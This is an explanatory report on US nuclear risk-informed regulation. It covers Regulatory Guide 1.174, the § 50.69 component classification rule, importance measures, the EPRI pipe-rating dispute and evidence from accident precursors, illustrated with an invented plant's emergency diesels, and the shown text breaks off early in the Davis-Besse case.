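Regulatory Guide 1.174 divides a plant's defense in depth into four layers: a robust design that makes accidents less likely, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds in radioactive material, and measures that protect the public, such as siting and evacuation. Revision 3 lists seven considerations for judging whether a change weakens these layers. The table applies those considerations to the diesel request.

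| What the owner must preserve | How less diesel testing bears on it |
|---|---|
| A reasonable balance among the layers | It weakens the layer that prevents core damage after the grid fails |
| Capable design features, without too much reliance on programs such as inspection and training | No effect, unless the owner offers a new procedure in exchange |
| Redundancy, independence and diversity | Both diesels remain, but each is less reliable |
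| Defenses against common-cause failure | A shared fault, such as bad fuel, could stay hidden in both machines for longer |
| Several barriers against radioactive releases | More frequent blackouts would more often leave powered containment equipment, such as sprays, without electricity |
| Defenses against human error | The crew would have to start the steam-driven pump in an emergency more often |
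| The intent of the plant's design criteria | The on-site supply must still be able to cool the core without the grid |

An owner may use the PRA to support these answers, but not as the only basis for showing that the layers stay in balance. For common-cause failure, the owner also has to consider, without relying on the model, whether the change introduces a new shared cause, makes an existing one more likely, creates a new link between machines, or weakens an existing defense. In the diesel request, the last possibility deserves the most attention because routine testing is one way crews find shared faults before an emergency.

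The wording of this part was contentious. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* covers comments from the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association), Westinghouse and two plant operators, Southern Nuclear and Exelon. The institute said the draft's "factors" might be too prescriptive, and the staff renamed them "considerations". The institute also wanted to delete the one on design criteria, arguing that the regulations already include those criteria and that nobody had defined their "intent". The staff kept it because they want owners to think about what a criterion is for as well as whether the plant complies with it. When the institute asked whether small effects on several considerations could add up to a significant one, the staff agreed and added this to the text.

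To maintain safety margins, the plant must still meet the codes and standards that the NRC has approved, and the results of its safety analysis must stay within their limits. An owner who proposes a new limit must leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

### Credit for a backup generator

Suppose the owner also offers to keep a portable generator on site and use it if both diesels and the steam-driven pump fail. It fails 30 percent of the time. If it fails independently of everything else, the blackout sequence becomes:

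0.3 × 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ below the current figure, so the request reduces risk with the generator. The 30 percent estimate does not need to be very accurate, since the sequence would stay below its current frequency as long as the generator failed less than about 58 percent of the time. The generator's independence matters much more than the accuracy of that estimate.

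The steam-driven pump has a 10 percent probability of failing, and 7 of those 10 percentage points come from the crew not starting it in time. The same crew would have to connect the generator. Bad fuel that stopped both diesels could also stop the generator if it shared their tank. The table shows the result if such dependencies are complete, meaning that the first failure always brings the second.

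| Assumption about the generator | Blackout sequence, per year | Change from the current 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | +3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fails 30 percent of the time, independently | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also fails whenever the crew fails to start the steam-driven pump | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | +1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also fails whenever a shared cause disables both diesels | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | +1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

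Either dependency alone turns the reduction back into an increase that requires the owner to show the plant's total CDF. With both, the increase would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the generator would offset only about a fifth of the effect of less testing.

The guide lets an owner count a measure like this, and the staff give skid-mounted temporary power supplies as an example. If the request depends on the generator, the PRA has to include it. The PRA must also match the plant as built and run, so the 30 percent figure has to apply to this generator and this crew. The submission lists each operator action in the PRA that affects the request, with its error probability. If a new action matters to a layer of defense, the owner has to demonstrate that it is highly reliable, which would be hard with a crew that has never practiced connecting the generator in the dark.

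The owner must also explain why the plant would not rely too heavily on the generator. The staff prefer permanent engineered systems, and they may consider reliance excessive if a program replaces an engineered system or if the program's failure could disable one. The second concern would apply if the crew might connect the generator wrongly and damage the electrical equipment that the diesels supply. If the measure covers only a temporary condition, the owner has to show that the condition will be rare or brief enough.

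In other NRC processes, such a generator earns no credit. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) describes how an owner seeking an exemption or license amendment can show that a compliance problem has minimal effect on safety. The problem must add less than 10⁻⁷ a year to CDF and less than 10⁻⁸ a year to LERF, and the analyst may not count any compensating action. A problem that added 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF would be 30 times the CDF limit, no matter how much the generator reduced the risk.

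### Combined requests and accumulated risk

The diesel schedule and the generator would go to the NRC as a combined request. The owner has to quantify each part separately, because the net figure can hide an increase. With the generator and the current test schedule, the blackout sequence would have a frequency of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Less testing would raise it to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. A reviewer who saw only the net reduction of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ could miss that less testing would cancel 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the generator's benefit.

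The NRC staff also restrict which changes an owner can combine to offset a rise in risk. The changes in a request should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system or accident sequence, though the staff do not rule out unrelated changes. A combined request should not increase the risk from significant accident sequences or create significant new ones. Owners should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements against an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

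The blackout sequence makes up about 10 percent of the invented plant's total CDF, and the staff give sequences above 5 percent as an example of the more significant ones. The generator is an acceptable trade because it reduces the risk from that same sequence. Stronger earthquake bracing might reduce total CDF by as much, but the blackout sequence would still rise to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the package would go against the guide. If the owner later asked to remove the generator, they would have to address whether the longer test interval was still acceptable.

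An owner could split an increase of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ into four requests of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, each small enough to avoid calculating the plant's total risk. The staff therefore expect owners to track the cumulative effect of changes. Ideally, the PRA already includes earlier changes. For approved or pending changes not yet in the model, the owner submits the calculated risk of each, any qualitative arguments and compensating measures that supported it, and a summary of monitoring results.

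Revision 3 contains no separate limit on the accumulated increase. At a plant with a total CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost six increases of 10⁻⁵ would fit below the benchmark of 10⁻⁴. Reviewers would have to use their discretion to stop such a series before the plant reached the benchmark. They have grounds to, since the staff expect an owner to use PRA to reduce risk as well as to increase it, and ask about cumulative effects when a request nears a limit.

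### Is the risk model good enough?

All these comparisons depend on the PRA, and in 1998 the NRC had no formal standard to check one against. By 2018 it had endorsed one written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how the staff use the standard and how outside experts review an owner's model against it. The version in force when Revision 3 came out covered CDF and LERF during full-power operation, for accidents that start inside the plant and for external hazards. Standards for shutdown periods and full Level 2 assessments were still being developed.

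The staff check the model's scope, its level of detail, whether its technical parts meet the standard, and how well it represents the actual plant. The standard grades the technical requirements in categories of increasing detail and realism. Category II, which represents generally accepted current practice, is enough for most requests. The more a decision relies on the model, the better the model must be, so an owner who relies mainly on traditional engineering can use a simpler one.

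Peer reviewers record their findings, and the owner submits its response to any that remain open. Since May 2017 the NRC has accepted an industry process for formally closing findings, and owners who meet its conditions do not have to submit the closed ones again with each new request. This saves work, but NRC reviewers of later requests see less of what the peer reviewers originally criticized.

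A model can pass peer review and still be unsuitable for a particular decision. The NRC adopted the term "PRA acceptability" after an internal dissent about staff who used "PRA quality" and "technical adequacy" interchangeably and sometimes wrongly. Westinghouse objected that the new term could cause confusion, because peer reviewers check a model against the standard without regard to any one request, and a request may need more detail in one system or less in another. The NRC kept the term but changed a sentence that had called peer review "important in ensuring PRA acceptability", and Revision 3 calls it "an important consideration". In the diesel request, a model that treated every loss of the grid as equally long could pass peer review and still be too crude, because the time available to connect a generator depends on such details.

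The owner must also account for whatever the model omits. If the 4 × 10⁻⁵ covered only full-power operation, the plant would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵ below the benchmark, and a reasoned argument that shutdown risk is small might be enough. At a total of 9 × 10⁻⁵, the argument would have to be much more convincing, and the staff might want more analysis. If the missing part could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for it, commission policy since 2004 calls for a PRA that meets the standard. The owner could instead narrow the change, for example by keeping the old diesel schedule during shutdown. Owners must also test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the outcome. For instance, doubling the common-cause share to 10 percent would make the increase 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is still in the middle range.

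### Monitoring after approval

The estimate of q = 0.03 is a prediction until the owner has tried the new schedule. If the true figure is 0.06, the blackout sequence would have a frequency of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, an increase of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC does not normally consider increases that large.

Monitoring is meant to catch this kind of error. The NRC staff worry most about a change that affects many components at once and leads to more failures than expected, including common-cause failures. They want owners to track equipment closely enough to find deterioration before it affects safety, to determine the causes of significant failures, and to check whether similar equipment has the same problem. Where the federal maintenance rule already requires suitable monitoring, owners can use those records. Where the estimates are uncertain, the staff expect owners to introduce the change gradually.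 For example, the owner of the invented plant might move one diesel to the longer interval first.

But less testing produces less evidence. If the owner tested each diesel every three months instead of every month, the two machines would make 8 test starts a year instead of 24. Counting only failed starts, a q of 0.03 would mean about one failure every four years, and a q of 0.06 about one every two years. Telling these apart could take a decade or more of the plant's own records. The staff therefore recommend coordinating with programs that collect operating experience across the industry, although pooled records may miss a fault specific to one plant.

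Owners keep monitoring results on site for inspectors and do not have to report them to the NRC as they come in. If the PRA does not yet reflect the change, they summarize the results in later requests.

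## How does risk-informed classification change what a component must satisfy?

Regulatory Guide 1.174 suits a request about one requirement, such as how often to test two diesels. But special treatment covers all of a plant's safety-related components, and an owner may believe that many of them barely affect risk. To get relief for all of those at once, the owner needs a way to sort the plant's components by how much they affect risk. The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, tried to do this in the 1990s.

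### The South Texas exemption

In March 1996 the operator asked the NRC to let it grade its quality-assurance program by risk. Components would keep their safety-related label, but those with little effect on risk would get less quality assurance. The NRC approved the program in November 1997, after long discussions.

The program saved less than the operator had hoped because it relaxed only one of the requirements for minor parts. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2004), the notice that announced the later rule, replacements still had to meet the requirements for earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment.

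In July 1999 the operator therefore asked for an exemption from many special treatment rules for every component it had rated as having low or no risk significance. The NRC approved the exemption in August 2001. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* calls that review a "proof-of-concept" for sorting components by risk and adjusting their treatment.

By then the commissioners had already decided to write a rule. In 1998 the staff had given them options, including changing the list of components that need special treatment and, more ambitiously, changing the technical requirements themselves. The commissioners approved work on the first in June 1999. The staff preferred a rule to a series of exemptions because enough plants were interested and because outsiders could comment on a rule.

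The staff also considered redefining "safety-related" or adding a new term, such as "safety-significant", to the existing rules. They rejected both ideas because nothing would then have required owners to keep the downgraded components able to perform their functions. The new rule, § 50.69, sets requirements for those components. It took effect in December 2004 and is voluntary, and owners were slow to use it. The NRC approved the pilot application, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in December 2014. It has since counted applications for 73 reactor units, of which it has approved 67.

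### The four classes

The rule keeps the old division between safety-related and other components and adds a second one, based on safety significance. A function is safety-significant if losing it could seriously harm defense in depth, safety margin or risk. The two divisions produce four risk-informed safety classes, abbreviated RISC. The rule's current text, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets these duties:

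| Class | Safety-related? | Safety-significant? | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Keep all special treatment, check that it supports the performance assumed in the categorization, monitor the component, and report events that disable it |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | Keep any special treatment that already applies, and otherwise do the same as for RISC-1 |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Replace special treatment with lighter measures that give "reasonable confidence" that the component will still work in a design-basis accident |
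| RISC-4 | No | No | Nothing new, and any special treatment that applied can end |

RISC-3 components get most of the relief. The owner must still inspect and test these components periodically, correct faults promptly, and find the cause of significant ones. The formal quality-assurance program no longer applies, nor do most of the detailed rules on qualification, testing and repair. The fracture toughness requirements and the duty to assess risk before maintenance remain. Leakage tests end only for certain valves and penetrations in the containment wall, such as those no more than an inch across.

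The change often affects purchasing. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, describes the usual approach in *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025). A plant that needs a new RISC-3 valve can order an industrial-grade valve that is physically and functionally the same as the old one, and the supplier does not need a nuclear quality-assurance program. If the replacement differs from the original, the plant's engineers have to evaluate whether it meets the design requirements.

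The owner cannot remove a RISC-3 component or drop its function. If the deterministic rules require two pumps, the plant must keep both, even if the PRA shows that the second adds almost nothing to safety.

The owner also no longer has to report failures of these components to the NRC under the event-reporting rules, and the maintenance rule no longer requires the owner to monitor their performance. Instead, the owner must compare its own inspection and test data with the failure rates assumed in the risk analysis, and adjust a component's class or treatment if the component is performing worse than assumed. The owner must also do a full review at least once every two refueling outages.

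RISC-2 adds duties for some components that are not safety-related, such as the portable generator at the invented plant. If the owner counts on the generator to work 70 percent of the time and the categorization shows that it matters to safety, the owner has to make sure its treatment supports that figure.

### Measuring a component's importance

Owners generally sort components using *NEI 00-04*, a guideline the Nuclear Energy Institute issued in July 2005. The NRC endorsed it for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 in May 2006, and its staff were still reviewing applications against that version in 2025. The method has eight steps. Engineers collect information about the plant, identify the functions of a system, and rate the significance of its components. They then check defense in depth, assign provisional ratings to the functions, and test how much risk would rise if the low-rated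 components became less reliable. An expert panel reviews the result, and the owner records the final classes.

The rule makes owners categorize whole systems, because if they could pick individual components, they might overlook a function that a component performs for the rest of the system. Parts of the same component can still have different ratings. For a normally closed valve that only has to stay closed, the body may be significant and the motor that opens it may not.

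Analysts use two importance measures for components in the PRA. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of CDF that comes from sequences in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth is the CDF calculated as if the component had failed, divided by the normal CDF. The usual cutoffs are 0.005 for the first measure and 2 for the second, and a component above either one is a candidate for high significance.

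At the invented plant, the total CDF is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the blackout sequence accounts for 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ of it. Both diesels have to fail in that sequence, so every part of it counts toward the importance of each diesel:

Fussell-Vesely = 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.105

For the second measure, assume that one diesel is out of service for a reason that cannot affect the other. The second diesel then fails with its usual probability of 0.02, and the blackout sequence has a frequency of 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁵. The rest of the CDF, 3.58 × 10⁻⁵, does not change:

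Risk achievement worth = (3.58 × 10⁻⁵ + 6 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ 4 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.4

The diesel is above both cutoffs and stays in RISC-1. If the first diesel had failed from a cause the second might share, the second would fail about 7 percent of the time, and the ratio would be about 6.

The two measures can disagree, as these invented examples show:

| Component | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Above a cutoff? |
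|---|---|---|---|
| One emergency diesel | 0.105 | 2.4 | Both |
| Steam-driven pump, counting only mechanical failure (probability 0.03) | 0.03 | 1.9 | Fussell-Vesely only |
| Fuel tank that supplies both diesels and leaks with probability 10⁻⁵ | 0.0008 | 76 | Risk achievement worth only |
| Fan that cools one diesel, fails with probability 0.002 and matters on 5 percent of days | 0.0002 | 1.08 | Neither |

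The pump has a high Fussell-Vesely importance because it fails fairly often. The tank almost never fails, so it adds little to today's risk, but losing it would disable both diesels. Special care may be the reason the tank so rarely leaks, yet an owner who looked only at Fussell-Vesely importance would conclude that it needs none. Only the fan is a candidate for RISC-3.

Both measures are ratios, so they depend on everything else in the model. A pessimistic estimate of one hazard can therefore make equipment that protects against another look less important. Suppose a very pessimistic fire study raised the plant's total CDF to 10⁻⁴. The diesel's risk achievement worth would fall to 1.6 and its Fussell-Vesely importance to 0.042, although nothing about the diesel had changed.

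### Hazards and components outside the model

Many components do not appear in the PRA, so they have no importance measures. The rule requires a PRA only for accidents that start inside the plant at full power, but the categorization must also cover fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods.

Where an owner has no PRA for one of these, the guideline accepts simpler methods, such as a seismic margins analysis, in which engineers identify equipment that could bring the plant safely through a strong earthquake. The owner cannot relax treatment for any component that such an analysis relies on, however small its real contribution to risk. The NRC therefore expects the simpler methods to leave more components in the high-significance classes. Owners who want more relief have a reason to build a fuller PRA.

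Engineers next check defense in depth. They ask questions like those in Regulatory Guide 1.174 about the component's provisional rating, and also whether the emergency procedures depend on the component as the only way to perform an action. They look especially closely at the containment. Many of its valves have no effect on CDF because they act only after the core is damaged, but the owner must show that the containment still works as a barrier if those valves move to RISC-3.

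The expert panel makes the final decision. Its members must collectively have expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. For components that the PRA does not model, the panel must judge significance from the component's functions and the plant's experience. The panel can raise a low rating but generally cannot lower a high one that came from the quantitative criteria, although engineers can analyze the component in more detail and resubmit it.

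The NRC reviews the owner's rating process once, and the owner can then apply it to any component in the plant without NRC approval of each rating, according to the agency's inspection procedure, *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021). Inspectors later select three to five systems and check whether the owner followed the process. An error in one rating may go unnoticed unless inspectors happen to choose that system. With the diesel request in the previous section, by contrast, the NRC would see the specific change and its calculated risk before the owner made it.

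### Testing for worse reliability

Nobody knows how much less reliable a component becomes when it loses special treatment. According to the NRC procedure, it is difficult to link a specific change in treatment to a change in reliability. Under the rule, owners must therefore show that the increase in risk would be small even if the downgraded components failed somewhat more often.

Under the guideline, analysts multiply the failure rates of all the low-rated components in the PRA by 3 to 5, recalculate CDF and LERF, and compare the increases with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. They have to repeat the test each time they add a system, and include the systems they have already categorized.

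Raising all the rates together matters because low-rated components can back each other up. Suppose that, at the invented plant, all the sequences involving downgraded components add up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If each sequence requires one such component to fail, tripling the failure rates adds 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. That is acceptable, since the plant's total CDF stays well below 10⁻⁴. If each sequence requires two of them to fail independently, tripling both rates makes it nine times as frequent:

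Increase = (9 − 1) × 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The NRC does not normally consider an increase that large. If the analysts had raised the rates one at a time, each sequence would only have tripled, and they might have downgraded both components.

The test's clear weakness is that the factor of 3 is an assumption. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025), the factor roughly represents the upper tail of the distribution of failure rates for active equipment, such as pumps and motor-driven valves. That distribution comes largely from components that had special treatment. Monitoring is supposed to catch failure rates approaching the assumed values, and the data may be good enough for active equipment that is tested regularly, but pipes are a harder case.

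### The dispute over pipes

Pipes, tanks, heat exchangers and valve bodies are passive components whose job is to hold pressure. Few of them ever rupture, so estimates of rupture frequency rest on little data. The established method therefore ignores that frequency. Analysts assume that the pipe has broken and calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage follows. If it exceeds 10⁻⁴, they classify the pipe as highly significant.

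This method comes from Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2, where the NRC approved it in 2009. It replaced a stricter version that, in trials, had rated almost all passive equipment as significant. Every owner that had applied to use § 50.69 by mid-2025 relied on the newer method. According to the NRC staff, it considers only consequences because relaxing the rules on repair and replacement can change how often a pipe breaks but not what happens afterwards, so the rating stays valid under the new treatment.

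In August 2023 EPRI asked the NRC to approve a less conservative method. The method starts with ten fixed criteria that mark certain components as significant, such as the main reactor cooling system and tanks that supply emergency cooling water. EPRI derived them from decades of results at existing plants. Further criteria use the plant's own PRA to find risky pipes that the fixed list missed. In the original version, these PRA-based criteria depended mainly on the pipe's contribution to CDF, which is its break frequency multiplied by the conditional core damage probability. A pipe that was very unlikely to break could therefore get a low rating even if a break would almost certainly damage the core.

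NRC staff audited the method between September and December 2024, comparing its ratings with those from the Arkansas method at several types of plant. The two methods mostly agreed on the second of three classes of pressure equipment, but they rated many third-class components in flood-prone areas differently. These components had conditional core damage probabilities above 10⁻⁴, and some flood areas were above 10⁻³, yet EPRI's original criteria could have rated them low. The staff objected that owners could then repair them with nonmetallic materials that have little operating history, or with lower-quality materials with unknown failure rates. They asked EPRI either to justify the ratings or to set minimum repair standards for such components.

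EPRI replied in April 2025 that a high-consequence pipe is not necessarily a high-risk one, and that ignoring the break frequency leads owners to spend effort on pipes that contribute almost nothing to risk. It nevertheless revised two of the fixed criteria to explicitly cover floods and sprays that disable both halves of a redundant system. EPRI also dropped the two criteria that multiplied CDF by consequences and added a limit on consequences alone, so any pipe whose conditional core damage probability exceeds 10⁻² is now significant, however rarely it breaks.

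Two invented pipes show the effect, assuming that none of the fixed criteria applies to them:

| | Pipe A | Pipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Break frequency per year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Conditional core damage probability | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to CDF per year | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rating by the Arkansas method | High | High |
| Rating by EPRI's 2023 version | Low | Low |
| Rating by EPRI's revised version | Low | High |

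The revision catches pipe B. Pipe A remains in the low class, although its conditional core damage probability is 50 times the Arkansas limit.

The NRC approved the revised method on July 15, 2025, without adding restrictions. It had apparently considered some, judging by the subject line of an email it sent EPRI five weeks earlier, James's *Proposed Limitations and Conditions to be Contained in the Safety Evaluation* (2025). The method itself still applies only to designs like those EPRI studied, and a plant licensed to operate after 2018 would have to justify using it.

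The staff relied on more than the break frequencies. They found the fixed criteria broadly consistent with the Arkansas results and expected those criteria to identify most of the important pipes. In the plants they audited, the PRA-based limits added no components. Owners must also have sound programs against corrosion and erosion. The staff accepted one remaining backup with a failure probability of about 10⁻² as a reasonable basis for the new limit on consequences.

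The NRC staff were less satisfied with EPRI's factor of 3, which EPRI had borrowed from the guideline for active equipment. The *Regulatory Audit Report* records that the staff had asked during the audit for data on how failure rates changed after owners downgraded pipes. In the final evaluation, they still found no technical basis for estimating that change. They accepted the factor for this method, largely because EPRI expected most owners to keep replacing pipes with the same kind of pipe, but declined to approve it for passive components in general. The staff then concluded that their approval did not depend on the test.

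EPRI's argument works well for ranking pipes as they are today but is a weaker reason to change their treatment, because the low break frequencies come mostly from pipes that owners inspected and repaired under the stricter rules. The staff considered a pipe at both of the new limits, with a conditional core damage probability of 10⁻² and a contribution to CDF of 10⁻⁶ a year. Such a pipe would break once in 10,000 years, and the staff thought it unlikely that a repair with unfamiliar material would make breaks hundreds of times more frequent. But a tenfold increase would add 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the plant's CDF, close to the most the NRC normally considers for a single change. This is less worrying because the audit suggests that few pipes are near those limits.

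Monitoring may not give much warning either. The NRC staff noted that pipes fail so rarely that one or two failures could push the estimated rate for a type of piping past the threefold increase in the test.

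## What have plants gained, and has safety held up?

Most US reactors now have some form of risk-informed relief. By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved 65 of 71 unit applications for risk-informed completion times, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. These give owners longer to repair equipment when the calculated risk is low. The report also lists 67 approvals for § 50.69, up from 63 in an earlier edition. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists 95 operating commercial reactors, so each program covers about 70 percent of them. Approvals overstate how much has changed inside the plants, because an owner may classify one system at a time and leave the rest unchanged.

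### Longer repair times

A plant's license includes technical specifications, which limit how long important equipment may be out of service. An owner who misses the deadline usually has to shut the reactor down. Under the newer program, the owner calculates the deadline from the equipment out of service that day, with a maximum of 30 days. The industry's guideline allows the repair to continue until the added chance of core damage reaches 10⁻⁵.

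The invented plant shows how much the answer depends on what else is broken. Its total core damage frequency (CDF) is 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year with everything in its usual state.

| Out of service | Added CDF while it lasts, per year | Time to reach 10⁻⁵ | Repair time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel, for a reason that cannot affect the other | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 65 days | 30 days |
| One diesel, for a reason the other may share | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 days | 18 days |
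| One diesel and the steam-driven pump | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 days | 6 days |

The crew has to find out quickly why the diesel failed, because the cause changes the deadline by almost two weeks. A fixed deadline would be the same for the first two rows.

The risk from using the allowance repeatedly can also add up. If the owner took both diesels out for 30 days each year, one after the other, the average CDF would rise by about 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, close to the largest increase the NRC normally considers for a single change. Owners therefore have to compare the accumulated risk periodically with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

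### Fire protection and pipe inspection

After the 1975 Browns Ferry fire, the NRC wrote prescriptive fire rules. For example, where cables for redundant shutdown equipment run through the same area, an owner can separate them with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or keep them 20 feet apart with detectors and automatic sprinklers. Many older plants could not meet these rules everywhere and received exemptions. Since 2004, owners have been able to switch to NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard, and justify some arrangements with fire modeling and a fire PRA. Owners of close to half of US reactors chose to switch.

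Pipe inspection changed earlier, starting in the late 1990s. The engineering code had required owners to examine a quarter of the main welds in the reactor's cooling pipes every ten years. Under the risk-informed programs that most US plants adopted, owners typically examine about a tenth, chosen by how likely damage is and how serious a break would be. Workers receive less radiation because they spend less time next to the pipes. Owners also examine places where corrosion or thermal fatigue is likely more closely, so the smaller sample may find more cracks than the old one did.

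In 2025 the NRC was still extending the approach to repairs. Several owners had asked to use an engineering code case, N-752, that lets them repair and replace some less important pressure equipment under lighter rules, and the agency was reviewing their requests. It had to remind owners that its quality-assurance rules, in risk-informed form, still apply to that equipment.

### Savings

The NRC counts approvals but not how much money owners gain from them. The best evidence that owners benefit is that they keep applying voluntarily, even though they pay for the risk models, the peer reviews and the NRC's time. This shows that they expect to come out ahead, but not by how much. The decade between the § 50.69 rule and its first approval suggests that the expected gain was at first too small or too uncertain to cover the cost.

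US reactors produced about two-thirds of their maximum output in 1990 and about 90 percent by 2002. People sometimes cite this rise as evidence that risk-informed regulation helped plants, but most of it came before § 50.69 existed and before any plant had risk-informed completion times, so it cannot show what those programs added. Shorter refueling outages, better maintenance and new owners all contributed. PRA may have helped owners plan maintenance, but the national average cannot separate its effect from the other causes.

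### Changes that reduced risk

PRAs have also led to new requirements and new equipment. The check-valve problem that Rasmussen's team found in 1975 was an early case. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand a station blackout for a set time, largely because risk studies had shown how much such blackouts contributed to the risk of core damage. The individual plant examinations of the following years led owners to report hundreds of improvements, though some were only planned and many were changes to procedures rather than equipment.

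Owners built fire PRAs under NFPA 805 to escape the prescriptive rules, but in doing so they often discovered cable routes that mattered more than anyone had assumed, and they committed to modifications as part of the switch. Working out the net effect on safety requires the size of each change, both the modifications made and the requirements dropped, and most of those figures come from the owners' own models.

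### The precursor record

Since its 1982 report on accident precursors, the NRC has continued to calculate how close reported events came to damaging a core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an equipment problem counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 10⁻⁶. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts instead calculate the probability of core damage given what happened, and the threshold is sometimes higher. Precursors at or above 10⁻⁴ are called "important", and those at or above 10⁻³ are called "significant".

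Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, or about one for every 13 years of reactor operation. This was the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. The two important precursors, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. The overall precursor rate showed no statistically significant trend, though it fell among boiling-water reactors. The rates of initiating events, losses of offsite power and diesel failures also showed no statistically significant trend.

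Emergency diesel generators are the exception to this reassuring picture. They were involved in sixteen precursors in the last three years, tying the record set in 1990–1992. The 2024 cases included a failed fan controller in a diesel room at the Catawba plant, where the degraded condition lasted 274 days, and a leaking valve at FitzPatrick, where it lasted 195. If the owner of the invented plant tested its diesels less often, similar faults could stay hidden for months, although Hunter does not link any of these failures to relaxed requirements.

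Hunter concluded that owners' risk management was effective and that there were no signs of rising risk from the "cumulative impact" of risk-informed initiatives. The data support a weaker claim. Even at a constant rate, 74 precursors would often split quite unevenly between two five-year periods by chance. The split would have to be about 28 to 46, a rise of more than 60 percent, to be significant on a standard statistical test. A doubling of the precursor rate is therefore unlikely, but a rise of a quarter could easily have gone undetected. The two important precursors, which carry most of the risk, are too few to show any trend.

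The accident record is even weaker evidence. US reactors have run for about 2,700 reactor-years without core damage since the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only core damage rates above about one in 900 per reactor-year, which is more than ten times the NRC's benchmark.

Published CDF figures do not settle whether safety has held up either. A plant's CDF can fall because analysts replaced a pessimistic assumption, or rise because they added a fire study, while the plant itself stays the same. A lower CDF is evidence of a safer plant only if the owner can identify the pump, procedure or failure record that changed.

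A flat trend would be hard to interpret even with more data, because no comparison group shows what would have happened without the relief. Better training or newer equipment could offset the harm from lighter treatment. Many approvals are also recent, and a valve bought to a lower standard may take decades to fail.

The relief also affects the data, because precursor analysts start from event reports, and owners need not file these for failures of downgraded components. This matters little if the classification is right, but if it is wrong, the NRC is less likely to hear about the failures that would expose the mistake.

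Inspections are a second source of information about precursors, and the NRC is cutting them back. One of the ten precursors in 2024, a diesel failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, had no event report, and analysts learned of it from an inspection finding. *Continuing its reform push NRC approves significant revisions to reactor oversight process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC decided to cut safety inspection resources by about 38 percent after reviewing past findings, unplanned shutdowns and precursors. Inspectors had already begun doing the minimum number of checks per procedure in 2025, and the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 adds that the government shutdown left some of that year's inspections unfinished. A good record helped justify the cuts, but with fewer inspections, a good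 record in the future will be weaker evidence of safety.

The operator of South Texas won the first broad exemption from special treatment. The site had one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then three in 2024: a reactor trip that started two of the three diesels at one unit, a loss of grid power at the other, and a relief valve that was inoperable for a year. A single plant's record is too little evidence to show whether the exemption was safe or harmful.

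### Davis-Besse

The most serious US case since Three Mile Island involved Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio that the NRC had rated well. Its reactor vessel has a carbon steel lid about six inches thick, and the control rods enter through dozens of tubes in the lid, called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat into carbon steel if it leaks out and stays wet. The NRC and the industry had known this for about 30 years.

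In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A crack along a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but a crack around it can make the nozzle snap off, opening a hole in the reactor's cooling system. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection requires a shutdown, and all but two owners agreed to the date. One, the owner of D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan, proposed mid-January, and the NRC accepted because the unit had already been shut down for about a month that fall. The other, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

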